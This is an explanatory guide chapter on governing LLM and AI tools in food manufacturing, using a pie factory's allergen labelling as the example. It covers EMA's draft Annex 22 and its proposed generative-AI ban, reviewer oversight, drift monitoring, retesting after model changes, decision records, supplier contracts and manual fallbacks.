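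The rule that a model must do at least as well as the process it replaces is hard to apply. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, notes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of their current staff. The factory could measure it by planting errors. But if its technologists miss 10% of the allergens, about 30 test cases without a miss would be enough to show that an LLM matches them, which is far too low a standard for a severe allergen. The factory should therefore also set a fixed limit on misses that doesn't depend on staff performance.

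The draft also lets a company test a model less if a person makes the final decision. In return, the company has to define the reviewer's responsibility, monitor her training and performance, and keep records of the process. Depending on the risk, she may have to review every output. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* calls this a trade and says most teams have much more practice in testing software than in showing that a person reviews consistently. Even experienced reviewers miss many of an AI system's errors, so replacing testing with review is a poor trade unless the factory actually measures the reviewer's performance.

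### The ban on generative AI

The draft covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It says other models, including generative AI and LLMs, "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Drug makers could still use LLMs for non-critical work, with qualified people responsible for making sure the outputs are suitable.

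The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) objected to the draft, arguing that companies should be able to use LLMs and models that learn during use if they evaluate them rigorously and justify the risk. It considered the division into critical and non-critical uses too crude and said the draft didn't explain "direct impact". It also called the clause on human review too prescriptive and suggested that automatic monitoring could send only unusual outputs to an expert. That would save time, but it wouldn't help when an LLM overlooks mustard and its output shows no sign of uncertainty.

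Drapeau makes a stronger case for caution, although he expects the ban to soften. He argues that LLMs don't fit four of the draft's controls:

- nobody outside the developer can prove that the test documents weren't in the training data
- an LLM's explanation of its answer is only more text from the LLM, and may not describe how it reached the answer
- an LLM can be confident and wrong, so it can't be relied on to mark its own answer "undecided"
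- the provider of a hosted model can change it at any time

A food factory can avoid some of these problems. It can test the LLM on private specifications that suppliers wrote after the model's release, which can't have been in its training data. It can ask the LLM for the page and line that support each allergen it reports, and check those instead of trusting its explanation. Ordinary software can mark a result "undecided" whenever an ingredient has no match in the database. The provider's changes are harder to deal with.

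Copying the ban would probably stop the pie factory from using an LLM to compile allergen lists, even if a competent person checked every list. That seems too strict if the factory has tested the LLM and the reviewer reads the whole specification first. The ban would be sensible for a factory where neither is true.

The final guidance may not include the ban. EMA (2026) reported in February that the draft had drawn about 1,300 comments. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that many stakeholders didn't want the guidance to prohibit particular technologies outright. In May, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' working group, said the drafting group would decide whether to judge a model by its impact and the available safeguards instead of by its type, according to O'Connell's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026).

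EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open day for experts and a closed day for the drafting group. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions, which included whether safeguards can reliably catch invented data, how they can keep working after a model changes, and whether some critical decisions are beyond what any combination of safeguards and oversight could make acceptable. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) shows that people from industry and professional associations were due to lead all six topics, so the open day may have leaned towards the industry's view. EMA expects the workshop to produce a report.

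EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of giving the European Commission the final text of Annex 22 in the last quarter of 2026. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online still described it as a consultation draft. Until the final version appears, the ban remains a proposal that could change.

### Monitoring the system in use

The FSA Science Council says testing a system once isn't enough, because AI learns from and reacts to new data. Many systems don't learn during use, but they can still become less accurate as suppliers, products and equipment change. The Council suggests tracking false negatives, false positives, how often people override or challenge the AI, and alerts for drift.

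Misses are harder to count than false alarms, because somebody investigates each false alarm, while a label that the system wrongly clears looks like any other cleared label. The factory can estimate the miss rate by having someone read a sample of cleared specifications without seeing the AI's answers. It should add any errors found later through complaints, laboratory tests or audits. A small sample will usually contain no misses, so the factory should also test the system on specifications with known allergens.

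The override rate is hard to interpret on its own. If reviewers overrule the LLM on 4% of labels in January and 0.5% in June, the LLM may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. Planting 50 errors among the labels can help distinguish the two. If the reviewers still catch 45, the LLM has probably improved, but if they catch only 20, the reviewers are missing too many errors.

Drift in the inputs can give an earlier warning, because the factory can measure it without knowing the right answers. Suppose 2% of specifications normally contain an ingredient that the software can't match to the database. In a month with 200 specifications, the factory would expect about four. Such a count varies by roughly its square root, so a common alarm limit is

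4 + 3 × √4 = 10

The count would exceed ten by chance less than once in 300 months. If it reaches 16, something has changed; perhaps a new supplier uses its own names for spices. The factory could track the brightness of a camera's images in the same way.

Totals can hide a failure at one site or supplier. A consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online describes a drug maker that used AI to rate the seriousness of each departure from its procedures. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. But when the company compared a few months of ratings by site, it found that one site never had a high-risk case. The model had learned from a site that made sterile products, while this one did packaging. When a case lacked familiar words such as "sterile", the model rated it low or medium, including some cases that should have been rated high.

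This is one consultant's story about an unnamed client, but the same mistake could plausibly happen in food production. A pie factory should compare its results by supplier, production line and language, and check, for example, why one supplier's specifications never seem to list mustard.

### Retesting after a change

A test result may no longer apply after an important change. The draft Annex 22 would require drug makers to assess every change to the model, the system or the process around it, and to justify any decision not to retest. Most changes don't require repeating the whole test.

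| Change | What could go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New supplier | The model misreads an unfamiliar layout or language | Specifications from that supplier with known allergens |
| New recipe | A thicker layer of mash hides a bone from the X-ray machine | Test pieces inside the new pie |
| New camera or lamp | Defects look different from those in training | Trays with known defects, at normal line speed |
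| New model or new instructions to it | The model makes mistakes that the old one didn't | The full test set, plus some fresh cases |
| New rule | The software applies last year's list of allergens or limits | The new rule, and products approved under the old one |

When a model changes, the factory can save work by running the old and new versions on the same documents and reading only those where their results differ. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so it can't replace the full test.

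The reviewer may need retesting too when the model changes, because she has learned to look for the old model's mistakes. Drapeau would approve a reviewer only for a particular system, version and task, and assess her again after any important update. He would test whether she can catch specific faults, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure, instead of asking whether she "understands AI risk".

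#### When the provider changes the model

A factory may not know when its LLM has changed, though it usually knows when it has bought a new camera. Most businesses use hosted models, which run on the provider's computers. The factory's software sends the specification over the internet and receives an answer, so the provider can replace the model without changing what staff see on the screen.

Drapeau points out that the provider can also change the hidden instructions that accompany each request, the safety filters and the supporting infrastructure. An update that improves the model on average could still make it worse at reading German scans. The company that built the labelling software around the LLM can also change its own instructions or the program that turns scans into text.

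Some providers offer dated versions of their models that are meant to stay the same. The factory should choose one of these where it can, and avoid any setting that always selects the latest model. But providers eventually retire old versions, so this only postpones the retest.

The factory can also check for unannounced changes to the LLM by running a fixed set of difficult specifications every week. If an update makes the LLM miss 5% of such cases, a set of 50 has a 92% chance of exposing the problem. If the LLM misses only 1%, the chance is about 40%. The weekly set can detect a large change, but a pass doesn't show that the new model is safe. If the model's answers change for no known reason, the factory should stop relying on the model until it finds the cause.

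### One complete decision record

A useful record lets somebody who wasn't there work out what the AI reported, what the reviewer decided and why. Suppose the LLM misses the mustard in a new specification for the white sauce base.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Allergen list for the cod pie, recipe version 12 |
| AI system | The LLM's name and dated version, instructions version 6, labelling software version 3.2 |
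| Evidence the AI received | Sauce base specification, version 8, all 12 pages |
| AI's output, unedited | Milk and wheat present in the sauce base; mustard absent, citing page 2 |
| Reviewer's first answer, before she saw the output | Milk, wheat and mustard present |
| Evidence the reviewer saw | The same specification, and the supplier's email of 3 March |
| Human decision | Overrule the AI and add mustard to the sauce base |
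| Reason | The allergen table on page 9 lists mustard flour in the spice blend |
| Name, role and time | The reviewer's full name, allergen technologist, 4 March, 10:42 |
| Follow-up | New labels for the pie, lasagne and vegetable bake; old sleeves destroyed |

The AI's output and the human decision need separate entries that nobody can overwrite. If the software stored only the final allergen list, the LLM would appear to have found the mustard that the reviewer added, and the factory would never learn of the LLM's mistake. Reviewers need to record their reasons just as much when they agree with the AI as when they disagree. An investigator can see what the reviewer did from an entry such as "checked pages 1 to 12, no mustard listed, supplier confirmed the spice blend", but learns very little from "approved".

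New Food asks whether a business could reproduce and explain what the system and the reviewer did. A factory that uses a hosted LLM may be unable to reproduce its output later, because the provider may have retired the model. At the time of the check, the factory therefore has to save the output and the exact document the model was given. A newer model's explanation of why the old one missed an allergen such as mustard would only be a guess.

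The version number also helps if the factory discovers in June that the LLM misreads one supplier's tables. The factory can search the log for every label that this version read, much as it would trace a batch. A manufacturer with 2,000 label changes a year that last tested the LLM a week ago might have about 40 labels to reread, which would cost £800 at £20 each. If it last tested the LLM a year ago, it might have to reread all 2,000 at a cost of £40,000, and the wrong labels could be in the shops in the meantime.

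### What to put in the contract

The food business remains responsible for its food whatever the contract says, but a good contract makes it easier to notice and correct a failure. For tools built or configured for one customer, New Food suggests that the contract cover which uses the supplier has validated the system for, its performance, changes to the model, retesting, help with incidents, and what happens if the service stops. The FSA Science Council also wants suppliers to disclose what data they trained the system on and where it isn't reliable.

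For an allergen or release system, the pie factory could ask the supplier to:

- give 30 days' written notice of any change to the model, its instructions or the software around it
- keep the old version available until the factory has finished its own tests
- report serious errors within 24 hours, including errors found at other customers
- provide logs and technical help during a recall, including at night and at weekends
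- hand over the factory's records in a usable form if the contract ends or the supplier goes out of business

The periods are suggestions. Errors at the supplier's other customers matter because the pie factory's system will probably make them too. A supplier may not want to admit such errors, so its duty to report them should be explicit.

The supplier can't promise much about an LLM it rents from another company, so the factory should ask which company runs the model and whether that company gives notice of changes. EMA's workshop also discussed this problem, including how manufacturers can track changes and carry out independent audits when the safeguards run on someone else's cloud.

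If the provider of a mass-market chatbot won't promise notice of updates, the factory can still use the chatbot to draft training material but has good reason not to use it for allergen lists.

### Working without the AI

Every system will be unavailable at some point, and the factory may have to switch off a working system it no longer trusts. New Food cites an audit framework from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, that recommends a manual or partly manual fallback when performance drops below an acceptable level. The framework is for systems that involve personal data or automated decisions, but a fallback suits food safety too.

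The factory should decide in advance what triggers the fallback, and write it down. Reasonable triggers include a missed allergen, a failed weekly test, an unexplained change in the model's answers, and a drift alarm. Without written triggers, a manager with lorries waiting will probably keep using the system.

Whether people can take over depends on the amount of work. A manufacturer with 2,000 label changes a year has about eight each working day. If a technologist needs 45 minutes per change to read the specification and update the records by hand, the day's changes take six hours, which one person can manage. But nobody can inspect 1,500 pies an hour for bone and plastic as an X-ray machine does. If that machine fails, the factory has to stop the line, or hold the pies and run them through another machine later.

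Staff also need to practise working without the LLM. Every few months, a factory could do a day's label changes by hand and trace one batch from the sauce supplier to the shops. That would show whether the paper forms still match the current recipes and help people keep their skills.

The fallback must not depend on the same network as the AI. The FSA Science Council notes that a growing number of cyberattacks have shut down food businesses, affecting several sites and companies at once. An affected factory may lose its LLM, recipe database and email at the same time. It should keep a recent offline copy of its recipes, allergen records, batch records and recall contacts. If it can't confirm the allergens in a batch from these records, it should hold the batch until it can.
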